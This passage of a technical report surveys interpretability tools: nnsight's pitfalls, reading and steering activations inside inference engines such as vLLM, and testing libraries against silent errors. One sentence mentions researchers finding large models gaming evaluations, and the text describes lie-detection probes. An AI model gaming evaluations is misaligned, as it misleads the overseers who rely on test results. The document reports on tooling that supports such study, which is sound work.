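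The new design complicates debugging. Errors now occur inside a worker thread, in code that nnsight has extracted and compiled, so Python's normal error message wouldn't point to the researcher's original file. According to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, the library maps the line numbers back to that file and rebuilds the message, and a debug mode shows the full path. NDIF's developers must also maintain this error-handling code, which depends on how Python represents code.

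The new design also changes what the client has to serialise, or turn into data that can be sent to another machine. The old graph consisted of operations from a known list. Now the client has to send the researcher's code, together with any functions and values the code uses from outside the block. The other machine needs compatible software to run it, and its operator has to decide what to allow, because the request can contain nearly any Python. What to allow is a serious question on a shared service, though not on a researcher's own computer, and the old graph format made it easier to answer.

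### Known pitfalls

The order of the lines matters more in the new design than in the graph design, where the library had the full list of requests before the model started. Within a block, researchers now have to request activations in the order that the model computes them. If they request layer 5 and then layer 2, layer 2 has already run by the time the worker requests it. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* calls this a critical rule. The page for 0.6.2 is inconsistent about what happens when researchers break it. The main text warns of a deadlock, in which the program hangs, while the troubleshooting table lists an error message about a missed value.

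Leaving out `.save()` is probably the easiest mistake to make. The value disappears when the block ends, and the researcher notices when they try to use it.

In version 0.6.2, code placed after a `tracer.iter[:]` loop in the same block never runs. The loop covers every token generation step, but the worker doesn't detect which step is last, so it keeps waiting for another token after the final one. The page for 0.8.4 still recommends a fixed range, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, so that the rest of the block can run.

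A more dangerous mistake is to save an activation and then edit it without first making a copy. If a researcher saves a layer's output as `before`, sets that output to zero, and saves it again as `after`, both names refer to the same tensor in memory. Both then contain zeros, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the intervention changed nothing. The NDIF guide recommends saving a copy with `.clone()` before editing. The error is silent, and the old stand-ins could hide it too. It comes from how PyTorch handles memory, so nnsight can't easily prevent it.

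Activation patching adds another complication because it needs activations from two prompts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put both prompts in one batch, one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. The prompts pass through each layer together, and a single assignment copies the layer 5 activation for "Colosseum" onto the one for "Louvre", which changes the second answer from "Paris" to "Rome". If one prompt is shorter, the software pads it with filler tokens, and padding at the start shifts the position of every original token. A researcher who counts positions in the unpadded prompt will then patch the wrong token and get no error message.

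The alternative is to give each prompt its own block, which runs in its own worker thread. According to the NDIF guide, if both blocks use the same module, the researcher has to add a barrier, a command that makes one thread wait for the other. Without it, the second block may try to use a variable before the first has created it. However, the page for 0.6.2 has an example that shares an activation between two such blocks without a barrier, so researchers may want to test this on a small model first.

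### Depending on the original model's code

TransformerLens reimplements parts of attention, while nnsight works on the original code. Its `.source` feature rewrites the code of a module's forward pass so that the researcher can read or change the result of each operation. In GPT-2's attention module, for example, `attention_interface_0` is the first call to the function `attention_interface` in Hugging Face's code. The researcher gets the numbers that the original model computes, and nobody has to check a second implementation against it. But the operation's name comes from Hugging Face's code, so the experiment stops working if someone renames the function.

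Changes to what a module returns can do more harm than changes to names. In the documentation for 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, which is a Python container, with the residual stream as its first item. To set the layer's output to zero, the researcher writes:

```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0
```

In the documentation for 0.8.4, the same layer returns the tensor without the container. The tensor's first dimension is the batch, so `output[0]` now selects the first prompt. The old line still runs, and it gives the right result with a single prompt. With a batch of 32, it zeroes the layer's output for only the first prompt, without an error message. The change probably came from Hugging Face, since nnsight passes on whatever the module returns.

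TransformerLens users have some protection from this kind of change because the library's maintainers can update the adapter. With nnsight, each researcher with an old notebook has to do much of the adjusting. For a team with a fixed end date, nnsight's approach removes the recurring job of writing adapters, but the team has to build a more intricate core that depends on the internals of both Python and PyTorch. After the team leaves, somebody who understands that core has to keep it working.

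## Reading activations from a fast inference engine

TransformerLens and nnsight usually run a model through Hugging Face Transformers, which is easy to modify but slow at producing text in bulk. Companies that serve open-weight models to many users instead run them on an inference engine, such as vLLM. A researcher who needs activations from 100,000 replies, or from a model with a trillion parameters, has good reason to use an engine too. But engines are fast because they mix requests together, split models up and skip repeated work, which makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which token of which prompt.

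### Why engines are fast and hard to read

For each request, the model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the reply one token at a time (decode). The engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, so each decode pass only has to process the newest token. The GPU still has to load all the model's weights from memory to compute that one token, as Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* (2025). If thirty requests share the pass, the GPU loads the weights once for all thirty.

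vLLM therefore decides before every pass which requests to include, and new ones can join as others finish. This is called dynamic or continuous batching. It lays the tokens of all these requests end to end in one long sequence, without padding, and the attention step keeps each request from seeing the others' tokens.

Suppose request A is halfway through its reply when B and C arrive with prompts of five and four tokens. The next pass has ten rows: row 0 for A, rows 1 to 5 for B and rows 6 to 9 for C. In the following pass, each request needs only one row, so row 2, which held B's second token, now holds C's newest token. A hook that always reads row 2 will silently switch from one user's text to another's.

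Long prompts add a complication because the engine may process them in chunks over several passes. If a request's rows start at $s$ and the engine has already processed $n$ of its tokens, then row $i$ holds the token at position

$$p = n + (i - s)$$

in the original text, counting from zero. The tool needs all three numbers to label an activation correctly.

Memory management causes a different problem. vLLM divides the KV cache into small blocks, 16 tokens each by default, and allocates them as requests grow. When two prompts begin with the same text, the second can reuse the first one's blocks. This reuse, called prefix caching, is on by default. The model doesn't recompute the residual stream for the reused tokens, so a hook can't capture it.

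Prefix caching could also carry the effects of an intervention into later requests. If a researcher changes the residual stream in layer 10, the keys and values in later layers change too. These are cached, and a later request with the same opening but no intervention might reuse them. vLLM identifies reusable blocks by a fingerprint of their tokens and a few optional details, and Gordic's list of those details doesn't include interventions. A tool can turn prefix caching off, or add a "cache salt", an extra value in the fingerprint that stops other requests from reusing the blocks.

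Two further optimisations limit what hooks can read. With CUDA graphs, the engine records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it, which avoids the delay of launching each one from Python. The replay doesn't run any Python, so ordinary PyTorch hooks don't fire. Fused attention programs such as FlashAttention compute a head's output without storing the full table of attention weights, so a hook can't copy it.

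### Four ways to split a model

Large models don't fit on one GPU, and engines divide the work in four main ways, which they often combine.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer. With two GPUs, the last step of an MLP becomes

$$W a = W_1 a_1 + W_2 a_2$$

where each GPU holds half the neurons $a$ and the matching half of the weights $W$. Each computes one term, and then they exchange results and add them, so that both end up with the full sum. The residual stream is therefore the same on every GPU after this exchange, but the neurons are scattered. The "truth" to "lie" experiment changed neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 out of 14,336. If four GPUs each held a consecutive quarter, these would be on the first, second and third GPUs, and neuron 5490 would be number 1906 on its own GPU. The tool has to do this conversion, or the researcher will change the wrong neuron.

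Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or group of GPUs a consecutive run of layers, so a hook on layer 16 has to be on the machine that holds that layer. According to the vLLM project, pipeline parallelism needs less communication than tensor parallelism but doesn't by itself make a single request faster.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The engine places different experts on different GPUs, so the expert activations for neighbouring tokens may be on different machines. Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model and sends each request to one of them, so the tool has to collect the activations from the copy that processed the request.

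The interpretability company Goodfire avoided much of this difficulty by narrowing the task. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers modified SGLang, another inference engine, to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. They wanted the activations for training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Because they already had the text they wanted to study, they needed only prefill and could do without CUDA graphs, which mostly speed up decode. They read one layer's residual stream just after the GPUs had added up their results, so they didn't have to assemble it from pieces.

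The system processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten machines can process three billion tokens in about six hours, while a simpler approach takes close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

### How vLLM-Lens keeps track of requests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released vLLM-Lens in 2026 as a general tool for this kind of work. It is a plug-in, so users can install it without modifying vLLM itself. Its developers wanted to study very large models partly because researchers had found some behaviours, such as gaming evaluations, in GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) but not in smaller models.

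A researcher asks for activations by adding an argument to an ordinary vLLM request. This one asks for the residual stream at layer 20:

```python
params = SamplingParams(
    max_tokens=50,
    extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [20]},
)
```

Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, the project's package page, explains what happens next:

1. The plug-in intercepts the request and removes the extra argument. If the necessary PyTorch hooks aren't in place yet, it installs them in vLLM's worker processes, of which there is usually one per GPU.
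2. During each pass, the hook reads two pieces of vLLM's own bookkeeping: a list of the rows where each request begins, and a list of request identifiers. With these it can pick out the rows that belong to the request.
3. It copies the activations for those rows into ordinary computer memory and compresses them without loss.
4. When the reply is finished, the plug-in intercepts it, collects the activations from the workers and attaches them. It also trims any surplus, because vLLM sometimes starts computing tokens beyond the end of the reply.

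The same bookkeeping makes steering possible. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. In the simplest case, the hook for layer $\ell$ makes the change

$$h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h_{\ell,i} + \alpha v \qquad \text{for } s_r \le i < s_{r+1}$$

where $v$ is the vector, $\alpha$ sets its strength, and $s_r$ and $s_{r+1}$ are the first rows of request $r$ and of the next request. All other rows stay as they were. Under tensor parallelism, the plug-in has to steer on every GPU, because each one uses its own copy of the stream to compute its share of the next step. It captures activations from only one GPU, since the copies are identical.

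Researchers can therefore steer one request, run a probe on another and ask an ordinary question in a third, all in the same pass. Previously, they commonly generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers to study its activations. Cooney's description doesn't mention prefix caching, so anyone who steers many prompts with the same opening should check that the results stay the same with caching off.

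### The speed tests

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools by generating 1,000 replies to prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta. Each tool saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. The developers used each tool's default settings. For tools that don't set the batch size automatically, they started at 512 prompts and halved the number until the job fitted in memory.

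| Tool | Time, relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM, saving no activations | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

A job that takes ten minutes with vLLM-Lens would take about an hour and twenty minutes with Transformers and seven and a half hours with TransformerLens. Capturing the activations made vLLM about 20% slower, so it kept most of its speed advantage.

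Surprisingly, nnsight on vLLM was slower than Transformers without vLLM. A fast engine evidently doesn't help much if the code that extracts activations is slow. The developers attributed most of the delay to problems that a pending revision of nnsight addressed. In a provisional test, that revision matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower with the model split over four.

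The developers had also tuned vLLM-Lens on the computing cluster they used for the comparison, which may have favoured it. But they expected it to do better in realistic audits, where different requests need different operations, than in this uniform test. They didn't test nnsight's remote service.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reported similar patching times, but they timed a batch of short prompts. This test timed the generation of 1,000 whole replies, which is what an inference engine does best, so the two results don't conflict. Someone who patches a few prompts in GPT-2 would gain little from vLLM-Lens.

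The developers then ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing dialogues, using machines with four H100 GPUs each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs used | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

For Kimi-K2.5, vLLM-Lens spread the layers over four machines and split each layer over four GPUs. The run took a little over twice as long as the one for Gemma and used about 18 times as much GPU time. The table shows that these experiments are practical on very large models. The developers couldn't get a comparable result from nnsight, which ran out of memory, so the table doesn't show whether vLLM-Lens is faster than the alternatives at this scale.

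### What the other tools can reach

vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream. Researchers who want something else, such as the output of a single attention head, have to edit its source code or use another tool.

| Tool | What it can read | Can it change activations? | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes, by steering | About 20% slower than vLLM |
| nnsight on vLLM | Outputs of the engine's modules | Yes | Equal to vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional test |
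| interp-engine | 34 standard hook points | Yes | About 7 times as fast as Transformers in one demonstration |
| DMI-Lib | Nearly any activation, except attention weights under fused attention | No | About 6% slower than vLLM under moderate load |
| vLLM Hook | Activations and attention patterns | Yes | 5 to 8 times as long per token as vLLM, when saving every layer |

The figures come from different models, machines and amounts of captured data, so they don't amount to a ranking.

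*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a University of Maryland library designed to read activations without making the model wait. Its hook points are GPU operations instead of Python functions, so vLLM can record them as part of a CUDA graph. Each hook point copies an activation into reserved GPU memory, and the model continues running. A separate process moves the copies to main memory and uses a list prepared before the forward pass to match each copy to its request.

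Yu and colleagues compared this approach with others in Transformers on a single H100, reading activations at seven places per layer. DMI-Lib had an average overhead of 3.6%, against 46.9% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for nnsight. These overheads are relative to Transformers, which is much slower than vLLM, so the 3.6% doesn't mean that DMI-Lib improves on vLLM-Lens's 20%. DMI-Lib's overhead of roughly 6% for online serving is measured against the right baseline, but the two tools have not been compared directly.

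Reading an activation can also change it slightly. An engine may combine several operations and keep the intermediate values at high precision. A hook between those operations makes the engine write the values to memory in a lower-precision format, which rounds them. Yu and colleagues found that most hook points left the output identical to the last bit, but reading queries and keys in a 16-bit model changed it.

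The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast any software can copy activations out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream for one token takes about 8 kilobytes per layer. The attention weights are far larger. For a 2,000-token prompt, each of the 1,024 heads has a table of four million numbers, or roughly 8 gigabytes in total. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 of their hook points, including attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, compared with 807% for ordinary hooks. DMI-Lib lets users choose between waiting for all the data and skipping some requests. Skipping cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test, so it is useful for monitoring but not for an experiment that needs every prompt.

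There is another way to get attention patterns. A tool can save the queries $q$ and keys $k$, which are much smaller, and recompute the weights afterwards:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of each query. This is the formula for a standard transformer, and the tool has to save $q$ and $k$ after the model has added position information to them. The file names in IBM's *vLLM.hook* suggest that its attention tracker works in a similar way. IBM built this plug-in, known as vLLM Hook, for uses such as safety filters and steering as well as research.

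The slow result for vLLM Hook in the table comes from a test by Yu and colleagues that saved every layer's residual stream. They traced the delay to the plug-in making the model wait for each copy. IBM now offers an asynchronous saving mode, and reports low delays when users save only the last token's activations. vLLM Hook's speed therefore depends heavily on the settings, and this test isn't a good reason to rule it out for someone who needs one vector per prompt.

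interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released on 31 August 2026, aims for both speed and wide access. It runs on vLLM by default, and its 34 hook points have the same names in every model family, much as in TransformerLens. They even cover models with several parallel residual streams. Lin gives two speed figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash: about 7 times as fast as Transformers in a demonstration of one analysis method, and more than 40 times the throughput. The gap probably reflects the difference between finishing one reply sooner and handling many at once. Users can also choose a faster mode that takes more GPU memory.

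Lin's announcement compares interp-engine's speed with that of Transformers, but not with that of vLLM-Lens or the newer nnsight. The better evidence is that Neuronpedia, which still used nnsight for several models in January 2026, had moved all its production work to interp-engine by August. Lin says the extra speed allows larger models and higher usage limits for visitors.

### Speed or freedom

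Some experiments don't suit an inference engine. Engines are built for forward passes, so methods that use gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would affect the output, still need a tool like nnsight on an ordinary PyTorch model. So do experiments that change a calculation inside attention, because a fused program doesn't let researchers intervene partway through.

Other experiments fit better than they first appear to. vLLM-Lens has no command for activation patching, but a researcher could save the residual stream from a clean and a corrupted run and steer the corrupted run with the difference:

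$$h_{\text{corrupted}} + (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) = h_{\text{clean}}$$

Apart from rounding, this should give the same result as patching the residual stream at that token. It wouldn't work for a single head or neuron, because vLLM-Lens can't access those separately.

A tool built on an engine is the better choice for probes, steering and large-scale collection, and it may be the only practical one for models that need several machines. For detailed work on a model that fits on one GPU, the flexibility of nnsight or TransformerLens usually matters more than speed. A project can also use both, searching many replies with an engine and then studying a few closely in PyTorch.

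Engines will probably remain faster than Transformers in general because of how they schedule work and manage memory. The speed ranking among the engine-based tools is much less certain. NDIF has released newer versions of nnsight since the vLLM-Lens developers ran their tests, so the 10.6-fold gap for version 0.6.3 is out of date. TransformerLens also has a new design, and interp-engine didn't exist at the time. There seems to be no newer direct comparison, so a team choosing between these tools should time them on its own model and task.

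A team with a fixed end date could finish a narrow plug-in like vLLM-Lens, or a single collection run like Goodfire's. But these tools depend on the engine's internal bookkeeping, which its developers can change at any time. When vLLM-Lens came out, nnsight's vLLM backend worked with only one version of vLLM. Staying on an old version would keep a plug-in working but could rule out the newest large models, which are a main reason to use an inference engine.

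## Checking a library's results and keeping up with upstream changes

When a new version of vLLM renames something that a plug-in relies on, the plug-in usually crashes, and the error message shows which line needs fixing. A silent error gives wrong results without any message, and it is especially hard to spot in activations because nobody knows the right numbers in advance. The residual stream at one token of Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a list from the wrong token looks much the same. Researchers also run patching experiments hoping to learn something unexpected, so if a bug turns an effect of 0.7 into 0.2, they may well publish the 0.2 as a finding.

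Developers of inference engines can check their results more easily, since they can read the model's answers and run benchmarks, but silent errors can still take them months to trace. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a fault in how vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3. Five of every six layers in this model attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole text, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's answers stayed fluent even when they were wrong, as when it put the cost of a $29 sandwich order at $100, but its accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell by nearly 30%. The developers needed three months to find the cause.

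Gu and colleagues also collected 90 silent errors from the issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on benchmarks. About half of the errors came from the code for a particular model or from the low-level GPU programs it calls, and 19.4% were rounding problems with no mistake in the logic. An interpretability library adds its own code for finding, copying and renaming activations, and ordinary benchmarks don't test that code.

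### When a tuple became a tensor

The best-documented case in interpretability began with a clean-up of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers' *release notes* (2025) for version 4.54, dated 25 July 2025, present the clean-up as a response to complaints that the library was bloated and slow. Hugging Face had cut the code for the standard Llama models to 500 lines. Probably as part of this clean-up, Llama and Qwen layers began returning the residual stream as a tensor instead of wrapping it in a tuple. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but does not name them.

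A small array shows how. Suppose a batch has two prompts of three tokens each, and the model uses only two numbers per token:

```python
h = torch.tensor([
    [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]],      # prompt 0
    [[7, 8], [9, 10], [11, 12]],   # prompt 1
])
```

Before version 4.54, the layer's output was `(h,)`, and `output[0]` gave the whole tensor. From 4.54 on, the output is `h` itself.

| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
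|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Both prompts | Prompt 0 only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | `[[5, 6], [11, 12]]`, the last token of each prompt | `[2, 4, 6]`, the last number of every token in prompt 0 |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | `[[5, 6], [11, 12]]` | An error about too many indices |

In the second row, the researcher asks for two tokens and gets a slice across three. If the next line takes an average, the code runs without an error and returns a number. In the third row, the researcher makes the same request with one more colon, and the new version raises an error because `output[0]` now has only two dimensions. Some researchers therefore found out about the change immediately and others didn't, depending on whether they usually typed the extra colon.

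nnterp, the small library that Dumas built on nnsight, offers `model.layers_output[5]`, which gives the tensor whichever form the layer returns. It also tests each model when a user loads it. Those tests failed on the day 4.54 came out, so Dumas knew about the change at once.

### A test procedure

A maintainer can look for faults like this in a fixed order, starting with the whole model and then narrowing down.

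The maintainer first runs the same prompt through the library's model and the reference model, usually the one in Transformers, and finds the largest difference between their output logits. Both models need the same settings. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends 32-bit numbers and the plain "eager" version of attention, because faster versions can hide bugs. It also recommends starting with a single token and checking that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, is off.

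Two correct programs can still differ slightly, because they add numbers in a different order and round differently. With the settings above, the TransformerLens developers usually see differences below 0.00005, and they treat anything from 0.0001 up as suspicious. With the 16-bit numbers that people normally use for large models, differences of up to 0.01 are ordinary. To tell a small bug from rounding, the maintainer can repeat the test with 64-bit numbers. A 32-bit number has 24 bits of precision and a 64-bit one has 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about

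$$2^{53-24} = 2^{29} \approx 5 \times 10^{8}$$

If the difference falls by roughly eight orders of magnitude, rounding caused it, but if it stays the same size, the code has an error.

For a very large model, running everything in 64 bits may be impractical. Gu and colleagues instead measure how much rounding affects the reference itself. In essence, they compute

$$r = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert}$$

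for each component, where $X_T$ is its output in the software under test, $X_R$ is the reference output at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference output in 32 bits. Suppose rounding moves the reference by 0.02. A tested component that is off by 0.021 has a ratio of 1.05, and one that is off by 0.2 has a ratio of 10. In their experiments, correct components stayed well below 1.5, and faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093.

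Next, the maintainer compares activations at every hook point, in the order the model computes them. Errors carry forward, so the first mismatch shows where to look. For example, if the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the library may have the wrong number of key and value heads. If the embeddings don't match, the library may have left out a scaling step that Gemma models use.

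This step is necessary even when the logits match exactly. A hook point returns its input unchanged, so misplacing or misnaming one doesn't affect the model's output, but researchers who use it will study the wrong activation.

The third check covers shapes and normalisation. A layer's output should have one dimension for prompts, one for tokens and one for the numbers in the stream, and each token's attention weights should add up to 1. These tests need no reference model and take seconds. The shape test is enough to find the tuple problem, which leaves a tensor missing a dimension.

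The fourth test is an intervention, because a library that reads an activation correctly may still fail to change it. Sometimes a hook runs on a tensor that the model has already replaced, so editing it does nothing. Setting an activation to zero should normally change the output, but overwriting it with its own value should not.

The most informative interventions have a result the maintainer can work out beforehand. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes two such tests of a researcher's rewritten code for the J-Lens, which applies a matrix $J$ to a middle-layer activation before turning it into word scores. When $J$ leaves the activation unchanged, the result should equal that of an older method, the logit lens, and the difference was exactly zero. The researcher also nudged activations in the real network and compared the effects with the calculated gradients, and the largest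 relative error was 0.00000084.

Finally, the maintainer repeats all of this for every new release of the software the library depends on. A computer can run the tests on a schedule, but a person or an agent still has to work out why a test failed.

### What three libraries check, and what they miss

nnterp covers the third and fourth steps. It checks shapes, attention weights and the effect of interventions every time someone loads a model, and it also tries skipping layers. It runs Transformers' own code, so it has less need to compare outputs with a reference. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, users also get a warning if nobody has tested their combination of nnsight and Transformers versions, and they can then run the full suite themselves, on toy models if they want to save time.

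Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks rather than guarantees. One known gap is that a model might transform its attention weights again after the point where nnterp reads them. More generally, an activation can have the right shape and still be the wrong activation. If a library listed the attention heads in the wrong order, every row of weights would still add up to 1, and changing the weights would still change the output.

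TransformerBridge, the wrapper in TransformerLens 3, has the most thorough public test suite of the three. Its main phases compare the forward pass with Hugging Face's, check that hooks and gradients work, test the optional weight processing, and score the quality of generated text. Larson made the suite a required part of contributing an adapter.

The project's change log from summer 2026 contains an example of what such a suite can miss. AFMoE, the architecture of Arcee's Trinity models, passed the first three phases with full marks on a tiny model with random weights. The developers then tried a real model with 6 billion parameters. Folding the normalisation into the weights raised its loss from 2.34 to 10.87, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 50,000. The fault probably didn't show up in the tiny model because untrained normalisation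 scales usually equal 1, so folding them into the weights has no effect.

Other faults went unnoticed because of how the developers ran the tests. Weight processing crashed for one GLM family and silently gave slightly wrong results for StarCoder2. The only tests that would have caught these faults required a comparison with the old HookedTransformer, and the developers had switched that comparison off. The command that TransformerLens recommends to adapter authors also switches it off.

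A third fault affected TransformerBridge more widely. Its wrappers never left training mode, so for some models with dropout in their settings, the library randomly zeroed parts of the attention calculation during ordinary use. The developers found this only when they added a model whose small test version happened to have dropout turned on.

The suite also produces false alarms. M2M100, a translation model, scored 38.6 out of 100 for text quality even though its output matched Hugging Face's token for token. The test hadn't specified a target language, but someone had to investigate before the project could ignore the score.

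After a round of testing in July 2026, the TransformerLens developers had verified only 1,109 of the 15,585 models the library listed, or about 7%. Most of the rest share an architecture with a tested model, which is good evidence that the library handles them correctly but not proof, as AFMoE shows. The developers ran the tests on ordinary processors with enough memory for about 10 billion parameters, so for several of the largest families they could test only a miniature model.

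Lin reports that his team compared interp-engine, Neuronpedia's software, with other interpretability tools as well as with Transformers. They found several wrong outputs in the other tools and helped fix them. He doesn't say in the announcement which tools were affected or how serious the errors were, but the findings suggest that comparing independent programs is worth the effort. The scripts are public, so other projects can rerun them.

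Comparing tools can miss errors in a reference they all rely on. Transformers itself sometimes has faults. According to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.6.2*, that version fixed two generations of Qwen models that had stopped working with 8-bit numbers. If a similar fault changed the results but let the models keep running, a library that copied Transformers exactly would pass every comparison.

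### How much the software underneath changes

Hugging Face announced in its January 2026 notes for Transformers 5.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, that it would move from a minor release every five weeks to one every week. The actual pace has been slower. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22 to 29 October, which makes 22 minor releases in about nine months, or one every twelve or thirteen days, not counting patches.

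Most of these changes have nothing to do with interpretability, but a maintainer has to read the notes to find out which ones do. Version 5.21 listed four breaking changes. One of them split every model's input embeddings across GPUs by default when several GPUs share the work of a layer, so a tool that reads embeddings in that setup might need new code. The release also stopped vLLM from loading some models that come with their own code. Hugging Face fixed this three days later.

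Supporting a major version takes more work. For Transformers 5, the TransformerLens contributors had to change how the library decoded text, located position-encoding settings and handled start-of-text tokens. They also had to adapt to mixture-of-experts models returning the scores for choosing experts as a compact list of only the top few. Code that assumed the fourth score belonged to the fourth expert could have failed silently, as the tuple code did. Sentence Transformers, another library that depends on Transformers, responded by running its tests against both versions 4 and 5, according to NewReleases' *pypi sentence-transformers 5.2.1*.

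vLLM changes even faster by volume. The notes for vLLM 0.26.0 count 411 changes from 212 contributors in a single release. Among other things, that release rearranged how the KV cache stores keys and values and changed when some models can reuse cached text, and both could affect a tool that reads activations from the engine. PyTorch's feature releases are less frequent, but they can force more work on a user. The J-Lens researcher had to rewrite the method's code because PyTorch had stopped providing versions for Macs with Intel processors.

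New models also add work. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library has more than 400 architectures, up from 40 five years earlier, and gains one to three new models each week. Many handle speech or images and are of little interest to people who study language models.

There is no systematic record of how long interpretability libraries take to support a new model. In one case, under TransformerLens's old design, contributors finished merging support for the Allen Institute's OLMo models in early 2026, about two years after the first OLMo came out, building on several earlier attempts by different people. Counts of open issues are less useful because they mix bugs with feature requests. Ecosyste.ms recorded 72 open issues for Neuronpedia's platform in April 2026, but it is hard to estimate from that count how many hours of work they would take.

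A rough calculation suggests that fixing failed tests takes more effort than running the tests. Suppose a library supports 140 model families and tests one small model from each on every minor release of Transformers. At the current pace of about 29 releases a year, that is about 4,000 tests, which a few computers can handle. If 1% of the tests fail for a new reason and each failure takes three hours to understand and fix, the maintainers need 120 hours a year, or three working weeks, for this dependency alone. The 1% and the three hours are guesses, and one major version could take more than 120 hours by itself.

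### Pinning versions, and the price

The simplest defence is to pin, which means to require an exact version of each dependency:

```
transformers==4.53.0
```

A researcher who had pinned this version would never have run into the tuple problem. Pinning is right for a finished paper, since anyone who installs the same versions should get nearly the same numbers. It's also reasonable for a library that nobody will maintain.

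Pinning dependencies causes more problems over time for a library in active use. A new architecture normally needs a recent version of Transformers, so users of the pinned library can't study the newest models. They also miss security fixes, such as the stronger isolation of chat-template code in version 5.22.2, which Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists. Old versions of PyTorch may not run on new GPUs, and Transformers 5.21 raised its minimum Python version to 3.11.

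Pins can also conflict. vLLM 0.26.0 moved to Transformers 5.13, so a tool pinned to version 4 can't share an installation with it. When maintainers remove a pin, they face all the postponed changes at once (Transformers 5.0 alone contained 1,200 commits) and have trouble telling which one altered a result.

Hugging Face reduces this problem somewhat by continuing to fix older versions. When it patched version 5.12, it also maintained a separate 5.10 line, which vLLM planned to adopt first, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.12.1*. A sensible compromise for an interpretability library is to give users a tested range of versions and run its test suite every week against the newest release outside that range. The maintainers then learn about a change like the one in 4.54 before most users install it.

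### Can coding agents take over the upkeep?

Coding agents are good at writing adapters and tests and making small repairs, and the people who build these tools already use agents heavily. In April 2026, Larson announced a Claude-based tool for drafting adapters. In the summer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote dozens of adapters for TransformerLens in one large set of changes, which accounts for much of the library's recent growth. Claude also found old bugs, including the dropout fault, and removed a lot of duplicated code. Lin says Neuronpedia built interp-engine "with carefully directed and validated AI assistance".

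Projects now write documentation for agents too. nnterp includes a plain-text version of its manual for language models, and Dumas has set it to update automatically when the main documentation changes. TransformerLens has added instructions for agents that work on its code. Lin expects many people to use interp-engine by telling their own agent to use it.

Agents can also help with diagnosis. Gu and colleagues' system, Ekka, uses a language model to match components between two programs, writes code to make their activations comparable, and looks for the earliest component where the activations diverge. On 17 real faults in vLLM and SGLang, a single run, which could name up to three suspects, identified the faulty component 80% of the time. Two general coding agents with the same underlying model did much worse. Each diagnosis cost less than $30, far less than three months of developers'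 time. Ekka used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models, so a similar system would probably do better now.

Ekka requires the user to identify which program is wrong and supply a prompt that shows the problem, though, so somebody has to notice the silent error first. Regular comparison tests can catch some of these errors. AWS Neuron's *Deep dive* describes an agent that runs eight stages of such tests on models moved to Amazon's own AI chips.

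The TransformerLens change log is mixed evidence about how much supervision the agents needed. Claude's entries are careful and include measured differences and explanations of low scores. They are followed by about 25 short entries without Claude's name, though some of that work may also have involved AI. These later entries include "small bug fixes" and "Fixed flaws in llama4 and marian". Both adapters needed these corrections even though their first versions had received full marks for matching Hugging Face.

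Faster work on adapters hasn't cleared the backlog either. During the July round, the number of architectures on Hugging Face without an adapter fell only from 514 to 484. Forty-nine left the list, mostly because of new adapters, but 19 joined it. Each adapter also adds to the testing needed for every release.

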